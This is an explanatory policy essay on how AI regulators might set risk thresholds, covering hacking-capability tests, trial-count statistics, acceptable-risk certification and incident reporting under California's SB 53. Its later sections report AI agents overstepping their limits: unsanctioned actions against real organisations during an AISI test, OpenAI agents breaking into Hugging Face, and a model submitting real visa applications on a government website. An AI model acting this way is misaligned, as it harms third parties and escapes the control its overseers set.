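Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum threshold for hacking on a test rather than a dollar figure. Stronger safeguards would apply as soon as a model completed the whole 32-step attack even once, within a fixed limit on how much text it could process. They consider this justified whatever the true dollar figures are, because no model before 2026 had done so. An outside tester with access to the simulated network can repeat the test without anyone first having to agree on the cost of cybercrime.

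They dropped expected harm entirely when setting a threshold for another danger, the automation of AI research, because it could worsen many different harms and has no precedent. Their proposed threshold is AI progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, measured with an index that combines many benchmarks. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, 134 days apart, Anthropic's version of the index rose from 145 to 161, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold.

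The result of a fixed test still depends on choices such as the number of trials. A model that completes the simulated attack in 5 percent of its attempts has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten trials, and a 92 percent chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues try to guard against a lucky result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the method they name, a single success always meets that condition. The regulator would therefore have to fix the number of trials in advance, as they also recommend.

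A high score also doesn't show how much harm would follow. A legislator who wants to impose costly duties on any model that passes a hacking test still needs at least a rough estimate of the harm to explain why that ability is dangerous enough to justify those duties. Koessler and colleagues therefore wanted companies to use tests for everyday decisions and risk estimates to help set the tests' thresholds.

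### No official figure for acceptable risk

Better estimates would not help an auditor much without an official limit to compare them with. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) reviewed AI rules in the EU, China and the United States, along with the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and concluded that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Consistent with this, neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice sets a maximum probability.

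Levy and Perl propose dividing the work as aviation does. A public authority would first choose an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. Engineers would then test the system on many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper limit on how often it fails. This separates the political decision about how much risk to accept from the technical task of estimating it. The engineers don't need to examine the model's internals.

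The method suits a system like automatic braking, which Levy and Perl use as their example. Rain, glare and dirt on a camera are more or less random, so a random sample of them is a fair test. But someone who wants to misuse a model looks for the one request in a million that gets past its safeguards and repeats it. The certificate explicitly excludes malicious attacks, so it would provide little information about most of the harms in SB 1047 or SB 53.

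### A serious warning that did no damage

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* treats this as a serious incident. The investigators found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases the agents came close to succeeding and were stopped by human vigilance.

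The incident caused no damage, so it would not have met a harm threshold of $1,000, let alone $1 billion. A regulator who uses expected value can still learn from it, because it is evidence about how likely a worse incident is.

The regulator in the earlier example sees a 3 percent chance that danger A has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, not 1 in a million. This puts the expected loss at about $15 million a year, so the regulator declines the $20 million precaution. If a near miss then occurs that causes no loss but is twenty times as likely under the higher probability, the 3 percent rises to about 38 percent and the expected loss to about $191 million a year. The precaution is now well worth buying.

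The factor of twenty is invented. A real one would be hard to estimate because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. If the near miss were 1.2 times as likely under the higher figure, the expected loss would rise to just $18 million and the regulator still would not buy the precaution. But officials can't weigh the evidence if nobody reports it to them.

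SB 53 would not reliably bring such incidents to California's attention. Its reporting duty falls on developers, not outside testers, and a loss of control that injures nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer in certain ways. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener thought replacing SB 1047 with the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI asked in August for an amendment to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

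Some developers report harmless incidents anyway. Anthropic told the US government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. None were processed. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for disclosure.

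*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Koessler and colleagues had already recommended collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, because risk estimates lack data on both. A law could keep a high harm threshold for its most expensive duties and still require a report whenever a developer loses control of a model. Officials would have to sort through more reports, many of them trivial, but this would be far less burdensome than extending every duty to small harms.
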